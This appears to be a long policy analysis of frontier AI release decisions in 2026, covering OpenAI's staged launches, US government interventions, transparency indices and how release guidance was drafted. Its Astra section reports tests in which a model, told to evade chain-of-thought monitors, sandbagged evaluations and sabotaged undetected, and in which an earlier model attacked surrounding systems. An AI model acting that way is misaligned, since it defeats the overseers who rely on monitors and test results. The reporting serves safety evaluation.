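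On the same day, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for strengthening its safeguards: the break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might be Critical. The company had paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and restarted a large training run for future versions on 28 August.

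On 1 September, OpenAI rated Astra Critical, described the safeguards that a Critical model needs, and announced in the same post that Astra's were sufficient. It released the model two days later. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders had no earlier standard to judge it against.

The company did publish a lot of evidence. It wanted to prevent attacks by malicious users and harmful actions the model might take without permission. In tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in OpenAI's previous line. Classifiers and monitoring have to catch the requests the model doesn't refuse.

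To test for unauthorised actions, OpenAI gave both models very hard hacking tasks and planted opportunities to attack the surrounding systems instead. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to attack those systems in 56% of the tests that simulated the benchmark, and Astra never did.

But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of the launch, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. OpenAI's monitors read the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it acts. When testers instructed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations without being detected, and its sabotage sometimes went undetected too.

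OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's better behaviour, because the failures came mainly from tests in which people had told the model to hide what it was doing. That judgement is defensible, but good results in behavioural tests are somewhat less reassuring if a model can hide what it is doing. Another company with the same figures might have waited, and neither decision would have contradicted the Guidance.

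OpenAI released Astra in stages. It started with a limited set of organisations in its Daybreak Access programme and planned to add paying ChatGPT customers and API developers "in the coming days", as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported. For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI began with a small group of testers and planned to include customers of Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

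The company admitted that these limits had a downside. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that they would also prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to fix their own security flaws.

The stages were short compared with the nine months OpenAI took to release GPT-2. A trial of a few days with selected organisations can reveal software faults and obvious misbehaviour, but it would probably miss a criminal who plans a fraud over several weeks. Guideline 2 calls for this kind of limited trial but doesn't set a minimum period, so a few days is enough to comply.

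OpenAI also staged its November release of GPT-6 Cyber, a model built to find and exploit security flaws. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the company first gave access to selected customers of Daybreak Red, its tier for authorised security work such as penetration testing. It planned to extend access to all approved Daybreak Red customers "over the coming weeks".

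OpenAI said the model had helped develop working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, and that 588 were previously unknown. The company had disclosed 304 critical Linux findings to the maintainers, with proposed patches. It would be natural to make wider access depend on the maintainers' progress with those patches, but the announced plan gives only a timeframe in weeks.

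Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI gave up a public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. In November OpenAI confirmed that it had held the model back to meet its safety standards.

OpenAI had praised GPT-6 Astra on this point a few weeks earlier. It seems to have applied the same criterion to both models and reached opposite results, which suggests that its reviews can stop a product. But OpenAI has not published a pass mark, so outsiders can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra fell far short or only just missed.

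### The US government's part

In June 2026 the US government intervened in several releases, and President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary framework for reviewing "covered frontier models". According to TechCentral, developers can offer such a model to the government for up to 30 days before they release it to trusted partners.

The government gets early access for at most 30 days before the partners' access begins. This limit doesn't determine how long the partners have the model before the public does. If a company submits a model on 1 March and the government uses the whole period, partners could start on 31 March, and the public might get the model in April or in September.

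The government also used compulsory powers. On 12 June, citing national security, it issued an export-control directive that required Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell foreign users from American ones.

Two weeks later the government allowed Anthropic to offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organisations. Fable 5 was still unavailable, although it has more safeguards. Releasing Mythos first makes sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, but Anthropic had designed Fable on the principle that strong enough safeguards make a model suitable for almost anyone.

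Next, in late June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities but didn't publish their names. Before the launch, it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities.

The government asked for an early look. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that it would also approve access to GPT-5.6 customer by customer, according to a news report quoted in thezvi's *White House Will Ad Hoc Decide Who Can Individually Access GPT-5.6*. Altman said publicly that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he didn't like the government "picking the customers".

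OpenAI expected a wider launch "in the coming weeks" and argued that the arrangement shouldn't become permanent. The request was formally voluntary, but it came two weeks after the government had forced a competitor's models offline, so OpenAI had good reason to agree.

### What the shared advice settled

The table compares the three OpenAI decisions on the questions that the Guidance leaves open. The answers come from what the company and the press made public.

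| Question | GPT-5.6 (June) | GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-6.1 Astra (planned for October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable risk | No public definition | Risk of severe harm "sufficiently minimized", in OpenAI's judgement | Too high, because the model exceeded its authorised scope |
| Sufficient evidence | Presentation to the government, no public standard | Published test results, no public pass mark | Internal tests |
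| Final decision | OpenAI, with government approval of customers | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| First users | Vetted partners, names not published | Daybreak organisations, with testers for advanced cyber work | No public release |
| Length of the first stage | "Coming weeks" | Days for general use, no date for advanced cyber work | Does not apply |
| Competitors' releases | A competitor's model was the yardstick | Not among OpenAI's stated reasons | Not among the reported reasons |

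The model used for comparison in the first column was Anthropic's Mythos. An unnamed source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Under OpenAI's framework, a competitor's model is mainly a possible reason to relax safeguards, but the government used one as a reason to impose limits.

For both models it released, OpenAI took steps that Partnership on AI recommends. It kept the weights on its own servers and first gave access to a limited group of users whose identities it knew. For Astra, it also used outside red teams, published its findings and monitored the model after launch.

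There is now broad agreement on the methods of a cautious release. The Guidance may have contributed little to this agreement, since OpenAI was already using staged release four years before the Guidance appeared. The disagreements in 2026 were about when the results of those methods justify the next step and who gets to decide.

### Approving customers one by one

thezvi considered the GPT-5.6 arrangement close to the worst possible policy, though he preferred it to the government's earlier habit of doing nothing. His main complaint was that the White House was making opaque decisions about individual customers without a formal procedure. He expected it to treat Anthropic with more suspicion than OpenAI, and worried that officials would use approval as leverage in unrelated matters.

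He also doubted that anyone knew what "Mythos-like" meant. A model that reproduces one of Mythos's discoveries may not be able to do everything that makes Mythos unusual. If nobody has defined the test, a company can't prepare for it or show that it was treated unfairly.

The policy also slows only the release of models. OpenAI could keep training the next one at the same speed, so the gap between what companies use internally and what the public can buy would grow. The most capable models would then spend longer in the closed category, for which the Guidance lists the fewest practices.

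thezvi accepted that the first few weeks of delay cost little, because companies need some of that time for other preparations and many launches feel rushed anyway. He put the American lead over Chinese models at about nine months, so a two-month review would leave seven. Epoch AI's estimate that open models trail the frontier by about three months would leave only one.

The case for individual approval is stronger than the one the White House made in public. A model that can find unknown security flaws is useful to a hospital's security team but dangerous if a ransomware gang gets access to it. A rule based only on the model's capability would treat both customers the same, while an official who reviews each customer can tell them apart. Governments may also know about threats that companies can't study. OpenAI notes in its framework that nobody can fully assess nuclear risks without classified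 information.

Individual approval can also start before anyone has written a rule, and in June 2026 there was no rule for such models. That is a good argument for using it for a few weeks, but the argument weakens every month, because the government could use the time to publish its criteria. It still hasn't published the framework for its reviews.

### A review board and a system of tiers

Four researchers at Stanford University had proposed a more orderly way of judging cases individually. In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, called for a foundation models review board with members from universities, companies and civil society. It would work as follows:

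1. A developer announces which models are available and what research on them it considers most important.
2. A researcher submits a short proposal that explains the goals, the access needed and a plan for managing ethical and security risks.
3. At least three reviewers, including the developer, assess the proposal, and the board makes a recommendation.
4. The developer approves, rejects or postpones the request.
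5. If it approves, it gives the researcher the agreed access.

The developer could ignore the recommendation, but the wider community would see that it had. Liang and colleagues thought people reason better about a particular researcher, purpose and model than about openness in general. They expected shared norms to develop from a series of such decisions, much as courts develop law from cases. The White House also decided case by case in June, but it published no reasons and so set no precedents.

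The proposal covered only research access and explicitly excluded public releases, which limits how much of it would apply to Astra. A board can read a three-page proposal from a university laboratory, but it can't review millions of ChatGPT customers one by one. It could instead judge the launch as a whole, or the move from one stage to the next.

Liang and colleagues wanted developers who release a model in stages to widen access only after some time for analysis had passed and the model had met a safety standard. They didn't say how much time or which standard, but this is still more than the Guidance specifies.

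*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, from September 2026, would replace most individual release decisions with three tiers. Anyone could use the first tier, AI for learning, anonymously. Users of the second, AI for exploration, may have to register and identify themselves as capability rises. The third, frontier AI, would be open only to vetted organisations for vetted purposes. Regulators or an independent body would assign each system to a tier, because classification by developers lacks independent verification.

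The tier assignment depends on the system's capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its purpose and safety record. As in the Guidance, if these factors point to different tiers, the highest one applies, so a developer can't get a powerful agent into the lowest tier by calling it educational. If the developer hasn't shown that the safeguards work, the regulator can place the system one tier higher until the developer does so.

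This would settle who gets access more firmly than any of the 2026 decisions did. At the Astra launch, ordinary ChatGPT subscribers would not have received the model, even with its advanced cyber functions blocked, because a frontier model belongs in the top tier. Millions of people would have gone without a useful tool to prevent misuse that the safeguards might have stopped anyway.

Release decisions would still require judgement under the scheme. The tests that separate the second tier from the third measure dangerous capabilities, and in MAIAM, Toh and Jain suggest reusing the thresholds in developers' existing frameworks. Having a regulator apply these thresholds would be better than letting each company apply its own, but the companies would still decide how much risk is acceptable.

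### Discretion and fixed rules

Fixed rules treat similar companies alike and are hard to relax when a launch is close. Their main problem in this field is that tests go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new version from 20 recently disclosed vulnerabilities. A law that tied release to a score on the original test would have been obsolete within months.

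A company with discretion can handle such surprises better, but it can also use that discretion to justify what it already wanted to do. This risk is greatest when the people who interpret the results also set the pass mark after seeing them.

It therefore seems best to fix the procedure and leave room for judgement about the science. A rule can require a company to name its decision-maker, state its pass marks before the final tests and publish its reasons for any exception. It can also require a condition and a review date for each stage of access. These requirements don't depend on a particular benchmark, so a new model wouldn't make them obsolete.

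A company that published its pass marks before a launch would still choose them itself, and it might choose easy ones. But other experts could object before the launch instead of afterwards, and the company would have to make any later changes in public. It would have to keep some details secret, because an attacker could learn from the exact design of a test. Publishing a pass mark for refusals, such as refusing 95% of jailbreak attempts, would reveal very little.

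OpenAI could have announced that all approved customers would get access to GPT-6 Cyber once the maintainers had patched the critical Linux flaws, with a review after six weeks if they hadn't. Customers and maintainers would then have known what access depended on and how long the maintainers had before a review.

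## Checking whether providers follow the guidance

If a company publishes a condition for wider access before a launch, anyone can check later whether the company kept to it. Few practices in the Guidance allow a check like that. Nine of the 63 baseline practices for frontier models under restricted release begin with "establish", as in establishing monitoring procedures. A company could do that with forty people reviewing suspicious activity around the clock or with one employee who looks at a dashboard once a week.

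Partnership on AI asks for "comprehensive" cybersecurity standards and "sufficient" transparency without defining either term. In its lists for specialised models, some practices apply only "as appropriate to the model's intended domain and task", and the provider decides what is appropriate.

There are decent reasons for this. The same document has to suit a music start-up and OpenAI, and a numerical pass mark might be out of date within a year. But a provider can claim to follow such practices with little risk of being contradicted.

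The Guidance has no signatories, so a company that ignores it isn't breaking a promise. Partnership on AI's website carries statements from ten supporters, including people at Meta, Microsoft and Google. They praise the document and how it was developed, but none of them commits their organisation to it. The Guidance also has no auditor, so no one is responsible for checking whether companies follow it.

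### What an outsider can see

Following some of the 22 guidelines leaves more evidence than following others. This rough sorting is based on each guideline's main baseline practices for a frontier model under restricted release.

| How someone could check | Guidelines |
|---|---|
| From outside the company | Public reporting (9), documentation for developers (10), safeguards (11), feedback channels (19), environmental impact (20), synthetic media (21) |
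| With access to the company's records and staff | Responsible iteration (2), security (3), pre-systems card (4), risk management (5), internal evaluation (6), external evaluation (7), red teaming (8), monitoring (12), incident reporting (13), decommissioning (14), data workers (17), human rights (18) |
| Hardly at all, because the wording is too vague | Scanning for risks (1), transparency reporting standards (15), third-party inspection (16), labour-market risks (22) |

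An outsider can check the first group by reading the terms of use, trying to jailbreak the model or looking for a hidden mark in an image. The second group is the largest, and many of its practices would be fairly easy to audit. For example, an auditor could compare the date on a pre-systems card with the date research began.

Outsiders may not be able to see whether providers follow a practice, even when the guidance defines it precisely. For instance, data workers should earn more than the local living wage, but their pay is recorded in the contractors' accounts. According to Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), providers have not published research on worker abuse or on how they source this labour.

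Even an auditor with full access couldn't check whether providers follow the last group of guidelines, because they don't specify what counts as compliance. Attending one meeting a year might count as taking part in joint work on transparency standards, and each company chooses its own threshold for severe labour-market risk.

The groups overlap. Anyone can see whether a company has a channel for reporting incidents, but only an insider or a regulator knows whether it reported the serious ones.

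### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers have tried to measure what companies disclose, though not against the Guidance itself. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about each company's flagship model. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

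The researchers contacted 23 companies. Seven submitted reports on themselves, compared with 14 the year before, and the researchers compiled reports on six others, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two people independently scored every answer and agreed on 89.4% of them. The companies then saw their draft scores and could submit corrections, which raised the average total score by almost ten points.

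The average final score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the Index's history, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The researchers replaced more than half of the indicators, made several others stricter, and scored a different set of companies, fewer of which had reported on themselves. Still, some of the decline reflects less disclosure. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

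Two of the indicators directly concern release decisions. Seven of the 13 companies disclosed the stages of their model's release. Wan and colleagues cite the example of Google, which says testing may begin inside the company, continue with trusted outsiders and then reach a small share of users. Google's description begins with "as appropriate" and gives no dates, and its general condition for expanding is that the safeguards work as intended. A company can therefore earn the point without committing to much.

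Seven companies also disclosed risk thresholds, the levels at which they would withhold a model, test it further or allow normal use. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI did not. DeepSeek has since published its three levels for open release.

The Index measures openness rather than safety, so a company that published a reckless threshold would get the point, and a careful company that kept its threshold secret would not. IBM's score is good evidence that IBM is open about its practices, but only weak evidence that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

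A company that misses a point may still have published the relevant information. For the six companies that sent no report, Wan and colleagues also ran an AI agent to search for the same information. On average, the agent found material for 13 indicators per company that the human team had overlooked, and missed material for eight that the team had found. People still had to remove irrelevant results. An ordinary customer has little chance of finding information that a team of specialists overlooked.

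### Promises to the White House

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of whether companies keep voluntary safety promises, though it doesn't cover the release guidelines. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies signed eight commitments to the White House, on subjects such as red teaming, protecting model weights and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024.

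The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. (The paper also gives this as 22.9%, but 17% matches its scores for individual companies.) Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated audio and images, but many companies passed only because they don't make such models. Among the eight that do, the average was 84%.

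These scores have the same weakness as the Index. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence of action. Silence about security can even be sensible, because publishing the details of security measures can help attackers.

Still, Wan and colleagues found that eight of the 13 companies they studied described their measures against theft of model weights, partly because the Index had prompted new disclosures. This only hints that disclosure has improved, because the two studies cover different companies and ask different questions. The studies also share two researchers and much of their method, so their agreement on other points is weaker evidence than it seems.

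In Wang and colleagues' study, two authors separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator, and they initially disagreed on almost a quarter of them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the vague wording of the commitments and the uneven detail in the companies' documents. The Guidance is just as vague in places, so two auditors could easily reach different verdicts on the same company.

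Companies can also keep vague promises by taking small steps. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents child sexual exploitation from being detected. The researchers had decided to credit constructive steps even where a company's other behaviour contradicted them.

The study also cannot establish that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. The same could be true of the Guidance, since several large providers helped write it and may have described what they were already doing.

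### One provider and five guidelines

The two studies let readers compare OpenAI's public record with specific guidelines. OpenAI is a good test because it did best on the White House commitments. The evidence on red teaming comes from Wang and colleagues and describes OpenAI's record at the end of 2024. The rest comes from the Index and mostly concerns o3, OpenAI's flagship model in May 2025.

| Guideline | What the public record shows | What remains unknown |
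|---|---|---|
| External evaluation (7) | OpenAI names outside parties that it hired to evaluate risks | Whether they had enough access, computing power and time |
| Red teaming (8) | Internal and external red teaming, covering every risk area in the White House commitments | Whether the testers were independent enough, and whether OpenAI changed its plans because of them |
| Key ingredient list (9) | No points for basic facts about the model, training compute or properties of the data | Whether OpenAI withheld them for safety or for commercial reasons |
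| Incident reporting (13) | Five of seven points for monitoring after release, a group that includes incidents, bug bounties and feedback | Whether OpenAI told regulators and partners about every critical incident |
| Environmental impact (20) | Nothing on the energy, carbon or water used in training | The size of the impact |

The result is clearest for the environmental guideline. Under its baseline, providers should monitor and report the impact of developing and deploying the model, but OpenAI and nine other companies in the Index published no figures for training. Some companies publish the footprint of an average query, but nobody can work out the overall impact without the total number of queries.

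OpenAI appears to fail on the key ingredient list too, but it could point to the guideline's optional wording and its exception for risky details. The Index gives a company the point for basic facts only if it discloses all of them, from the model's size to the kinds of input it accepts, so a company that scores zero may still have disclosed some of them.

The record shows that external evaluation and red teaming took place, but reveals less about their quality. Launch documents can provide more evidence of it. For GPT-6 Astra in 2026, OpenAI published refusal rates under jailbreak attempts and admitted that its monitors had missed some sabotage. Such results are informative, but readers still have to trust the company's account of which tests it ran and which it left out.

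OpenAI, which has the best record on the White House commitments, fairly clearly fails one guideline and arguably fails another. On three others, the public evidence is favourable but incomplete. OpenAI could dispute even the clearer failure, since the guideline doesn't specify which figures to report.

### The case examples that Partnership on AI promised

Partnership on AI planned to do some of this checking itself. On the Guidance's website, it promised to bring together a group to apply the document "through yearly case examples or analysis via a public reporting process".

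Partnership on AI has published analysis but, as far as its website shows, no case examples of providers applying the Guidance. The posts listed under its *Safe Foundation Model Deployment* programme include workshop findings and papers on the value chain, and the newest is from November 2024. The organization has collected case examples for its separate framework on synthetic media.

*Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models* (Pratt and Tanjaya, 2025) examined what providers disclose after release. Providers collected some information on the effects of their models but generally didn't share it, partly because nobody had agreed who should document what, so each organisation could say that another was responsible. Companies also feared that disclosure would reveal trade secrets or attract lawsuits.

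The second report came out on 29 April 2026, according to Partnership on AI's *Resource Library*. It covers the 13 providers whose disclosures Smith described and divides four practices into 19 smaller processes. Partnership on AI rated the progress of "practice leaders" and everyone else.

| Practice | Leaders | The rest of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing information on usage | Significant | "Limited" in one table on the report's web page, "moderate" in another |
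| Enabling and sharing research on effects on society | Moderate | Moderate |
| Reporting incidents and policy violations | Moderate | Limited |
| Sharing user feedback | Moderate | Moderate |

These ratings measure change between 2025 and 2026, not adherence. A company that published nothing in 2025 and a little in 2026 has made progress but may still fall short of the baseline. All four practices concern the period after release, so the report barely covers the 11 guidelines for research and development and for the period before release. It does not cover pre-systems cards, for instance.

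Providers report child sexual abuse material that people upload or generate, but the public can't tell how common other kinds of misuse are. Providers also put more effort into collecting feedback about security flaws than about broader safety concerns, so someone who finds a way to steal data may have a clearer place to report it than a parent whose teenager got dangerous advice from a chatbot.

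In July 2026, Partnership on AI announced a larger project, the Global AI Progress Hub, where organisations will document their own work on responsible AI. An annual report will assess the entries, and the public should get access in spring 2027. Rebecca Finlay, Partnership on AI's chief executive, said that the field has plenty of principles but lacks "proof". She is right, but a company's description of its own work isn't proof either. The project's value depends on whether somebody checks the entries, and Partnership on AI didn't explain in the announcement how that would work.

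### Enforcement in the European Union

Unlike the Guidance, the EU Code has signatories. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Refusing to sign doesn't release Meta from the AI Act, but the company has to show in some other way that it complies.

The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Under the Act, it can demand documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

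The Guidance has no auditor, but the Commission can check what providers do, at least where the Guidance overlaps with the Act. If a company claims that outside testers had enough time with a model, the Commission can ask for the records. The Act also requires providers to document a model's known or estimated energy consumption for the Commission's AI Office, so a regulator can obtain a figure that most companies in the Index did not publish.

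The public may still never see the information that providers give regulators. Partnership on AI argues in its 2026 report that new laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move information out of public view, and that private disclosure can't create the trust that public disclosure does. Even so, a regulator with the full file can catch a false claim more easily than many readers who have only a summary.

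It is too early to credit the Code with making companies more open. Signatories scored slightly higher than other companies on the 2025 Index, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. But those scores are based on reports from May and June 2025, before the Code was published, and companies had only until September to correct them. Companies that were already more open were probably more willing to sign.

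There is better reason to think that legal duties matter in general. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that developers' own reporting on bias and environmental impact was sparse and had declined over time. It also found through interviews that companies often give such disclosures low priority unless they help sell the product or satisfy a regulator. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models don't cover data workers' wages, so a provider still has neither incentive on that guideline.

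## Assembling experts and writing the first draft

Partnership on AI wrote the Guidance with a working group of 15 people, a majority of whom (eight) worked for companies that train AI models, the kind of company the Guidance addresses. The European Union and the US government gave companies a smaller formal role in two comparable documents, though companies could still give their views.

### Partnership on AI's working group

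The work began in 2022 with meetings of Partnership on AI's Safety-Critical AI Steering Committee and formally started in April 2023 with a workshop that IBM co-hosted. The committee has included people from the American Civil Liberties Union and the Omidyar Network. Over the summer, Partnership on AI developed the text in workshops and meetings with the working group. Madhulika Srikumar, Partnership on AI's lead for AI safety, ran the project. The Guidance came out in October.

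| Background | Organisations | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Apple, Google, Google DeepMind, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 8 |
| Research and civil society | Ada Lovelace Institute, Alan Turing Institute, Berkeley Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Center for Governance of AI, The Future Society | 5 |
| Partnership on AI | Partnership on AI | 2 |

More than 40 institutions took part, but the public knows little about most of them. In its press release, Partnership on AI named eleven that it had consulted, all of which also had someone in the working group. The two dozen or more institutions outside the group may have done anything from attending a single workshop to commenting on every draft.

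No member of the group came from an organisation of data workers, although guideline 17 concerns their pay. The group also had no one from a company that only builds products on other companies' models. Some of the other institutions may have filled these gaps.

The companies' majority matters less than it seems, because nothing in Partnership on AI's account suggests that the group voted. In a group that works by agreement, one reluctant company can delay a sentence as effectively as eight can. Companies can also ignore voluntary guidance they dislike, so drafters have a reason to listen even to companies outside the group.

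A more specific concern is that Jerremy Holland was in the working group as an Apple employee and also chaired Partnership on AI's board. The board has a rule that it stays out of the content of projects, which is hard to keep when its chair helps with the drafting, even if he never uses his position to get his way.

The endorsements on the Guidance's website don't provide an outside view either. All ten supporters had a role at Partnership on AI. Six were current or former board members, two belonged to the steering committee and two to the working group. Their praise for the process may be sincere, but it was for something they had helped to run or write.

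### Consensus and the disclaimer

When Partnership on AI published the Guidance, Srikumar presented it as an example of the "consensus-based frameworks" that the field needs. But the website has a disclaimer that the text "should not be read as representing views from the individual contributors or organizations".

Such a disclaimer lets an employee of Google suggest better wording without first asking the company's lawyers to approve the whole document. It also lets a researcher slightly improve a weak section without seeming to endorse the result. If every organisation had had to sign the final text, the group might have needed another year or produced something much shorter.

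But the disclaimer also means that nobody can use the Guidance to show what a company agreed to, even if one of its employees was in the working group.

Partnership on AI also doesn't explain how the group resolved disagreements or which ones remained. It could have recorded them without naming anyone. If, for example, some members wanted a minimum period for outside testing and others thought any fixed period would be too rigid, Partnership on AI could have said so. Readers would then have known that "sufficient" time was a compromise, and they would have had something specific to respond to during the public comment period.

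### Independent chairs in the European Union

The European Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of the EU Code but had outside experts write it. On 30 July 2024 it invited organisations and individuals to take part. They had until 25 August to sign up, according to the European Commission. The office also ran a consultation that drew almost 430 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first plenary, held online on 30 September.

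The participants included model providers, downstream companies, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. The European Commission's web page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes how they divided into four working groups. The AI Office appointed one or more chairs, as well as vice-chairs, for each group from independent experts who had answered an open call.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text. They came from computer science, AI governance and law, according to IEU Monitoring's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024). The AI Office chose them for their expertise, experience and independence, and sought a balance of gender and geography. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independence includes the "absence of financial interests".

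This rule keeps company employees from writing the text, but few people are qualified to write it. Markus Anderljung of the Center for Governance of AI, a vice-chair for the EU Code, had also been in Partnership on AI's working group.

In each round, the participants discussed a draft in their working groups and could also comment in writing, usually within about two weeks. The groups discussed the first draft in the week of 18 November 2024. The European Commission says participants could speak, put questions to the chairs and answer the chairs' questions in interactive polls. The chairs were due to present the main points on 22 November, according to the privacy professionals' association IAPP's article *Looming challenges for the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*.

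Real discussion is hard on this scale. If the 1,000 participants had divided evenly among the four groups and each had spoken for two minutes, each group's meeting would have lasted more than eight hours. Most participants' influence therefore depended on a written comment or a poll vote, and the chairs had a lot of freedom in choosing which comments to accept.

Once the chairs had finished the Code, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, were to assess whether it was good enough, and the Commission could then formally approve it. No outside body checked the Guidance in a comparable way.

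The drafts are public, so anyone can see when a sentence changed, but it is harder to find out who asked for the change. One person used AsktheEU, a website for requesting EU documents, to ask for the names of the organisations and experts who contributed to each of the four rounds.

### Agency staff in the United States

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the US Commerce Department, used a simpler method for *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, known as AI 800-1. Staff at its AI Safety Institute wrote a full draft and published it for comment in July 2024. Companies could comment, but they were not members of a drafting group.

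This method makes clear who is responsible for every sentence. A small staff can also write a more consistent document than a committee that has to satisfy 15 people. The risk is that the staff build the draft before discovering a practical problem that a company employee on the drafting team could have pointed out in the first week.

Agency staff have no product to sell, but their superiors may want things that have little to do with safety. The institute later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In June 2026, Senator Ted Budd wrote about reports that officials had ordered the centre to stop publishing the results of its tests on frontier models (*CAISI Letter*, 2026).

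In November, after the centre had changed its name again, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. América TeVé's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, which carried the story in Spanish, says some critics fear that the centre's findings could be altered or suppressed to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more attention and money. The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

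These events came long after the 2024 draft and mostly concern testing, so they are no evidence that anyone interfered with AI 800-1. But they do show that keeping companies out of the drafting group doesn't guarantee independence from them, because a company with allies in the White House may not need to persuade the agency's staff.

### The three designs side by side

| Choice | The Guidance | EU Code | NIST AI 800-1 |
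|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the experts | Partnership on AI, without explaining its criteria | AI Office, after an open call | The agency, by hiring staff |
| Who writes | Partnership on AI with its working group | Independent chairs and vice-chairs | Agency staff |
| Role of companies | Members of the working group | Consulted, with their own workshops | Consulted through comments |
| Who settles disagreements | Not explained | The chairs | The agency |
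| Record of the drafting | First public version after the group's work, with a disclaimer | Successive public drafts | Public draft before the final version |
| Conflicts of interest | Members' employers listed, limits on funders | No financial interests for chairs | Federal ethics law for staff |

Suppose the drafters have to decide how long outside experts should get to test a frontier model. The experts want eight weeks, and a company that plans to launch soon offers one week. If the group needs everyone's agreement, it can either say nothing about testing time or ask for "sufficient" time, which each side can interpret differently. The Guidance uses this kind of open wording, though that doesn't prove its drafters had this argument.

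An independent chair or a NIST official can write "four weeks" and wait for complaints. The author can change the number if a company shows that its security checks alone take three weeks, but can leave it in place if the company only repeats that four weeks is too long. The author may still be wrong, but the draft gives people a definite proposal to criticise.

The rule on financial interests stops a chair from profiting directly from a weak code, but it doesn't apply to the participants and can do little about a researcher who hopes to work for one of the companies next year. It also means that most people who have recently trained a large model can't be chairs, since they usually work for a company or own shares in one.

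It therefore makes more sense to limit the role of people with financial interests than to exclude them. They can explain how a practice works, supply figures and point out mistakes, while someone else decides what the guidelines should ask for. The EU's design comes closest to this, as long as the people who decide also hear from other groups.

### Companies' access to the drafters

The EU's chairs heard from model providers more often than from anyone else. Providers could attend the working groups like other participants, but they also had their own workshops in all four drafting rounds. The European Commission says they could talk directly with the chairs and vice-chairs at these workshops.

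The first of these workshops took place on 23 October 2024, almost four weeks before the working groups met to discuss the first draft. Providers could therefore raise objections while the chairs were still deciding on the outline. When the third draft came out in March 2025, with only one round left, the European Commission wrote that the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and downstream companies.

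Two groups that campaign on corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in 2025 that the process gave large technology companies privileged access. The timetable supports their complaint about access, but finding out how much the companies changed the text would require comparing their requests with the drafts.

The Commission held the workshops because providers are the Code's main addressees. They would have to carry out its measures, but they could also refuse to sign. A code that no provider signed would have achieved little, so the chairs had to care about providers' reactions in a way they didn't about a university's. Meta did refuse, which also shows that the companies didn't get everything they wanted.

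The Guidance has no such trail. The working group had already finished the first version that the public saw, so outsiders can't trace a phrase to a company or anyone else.

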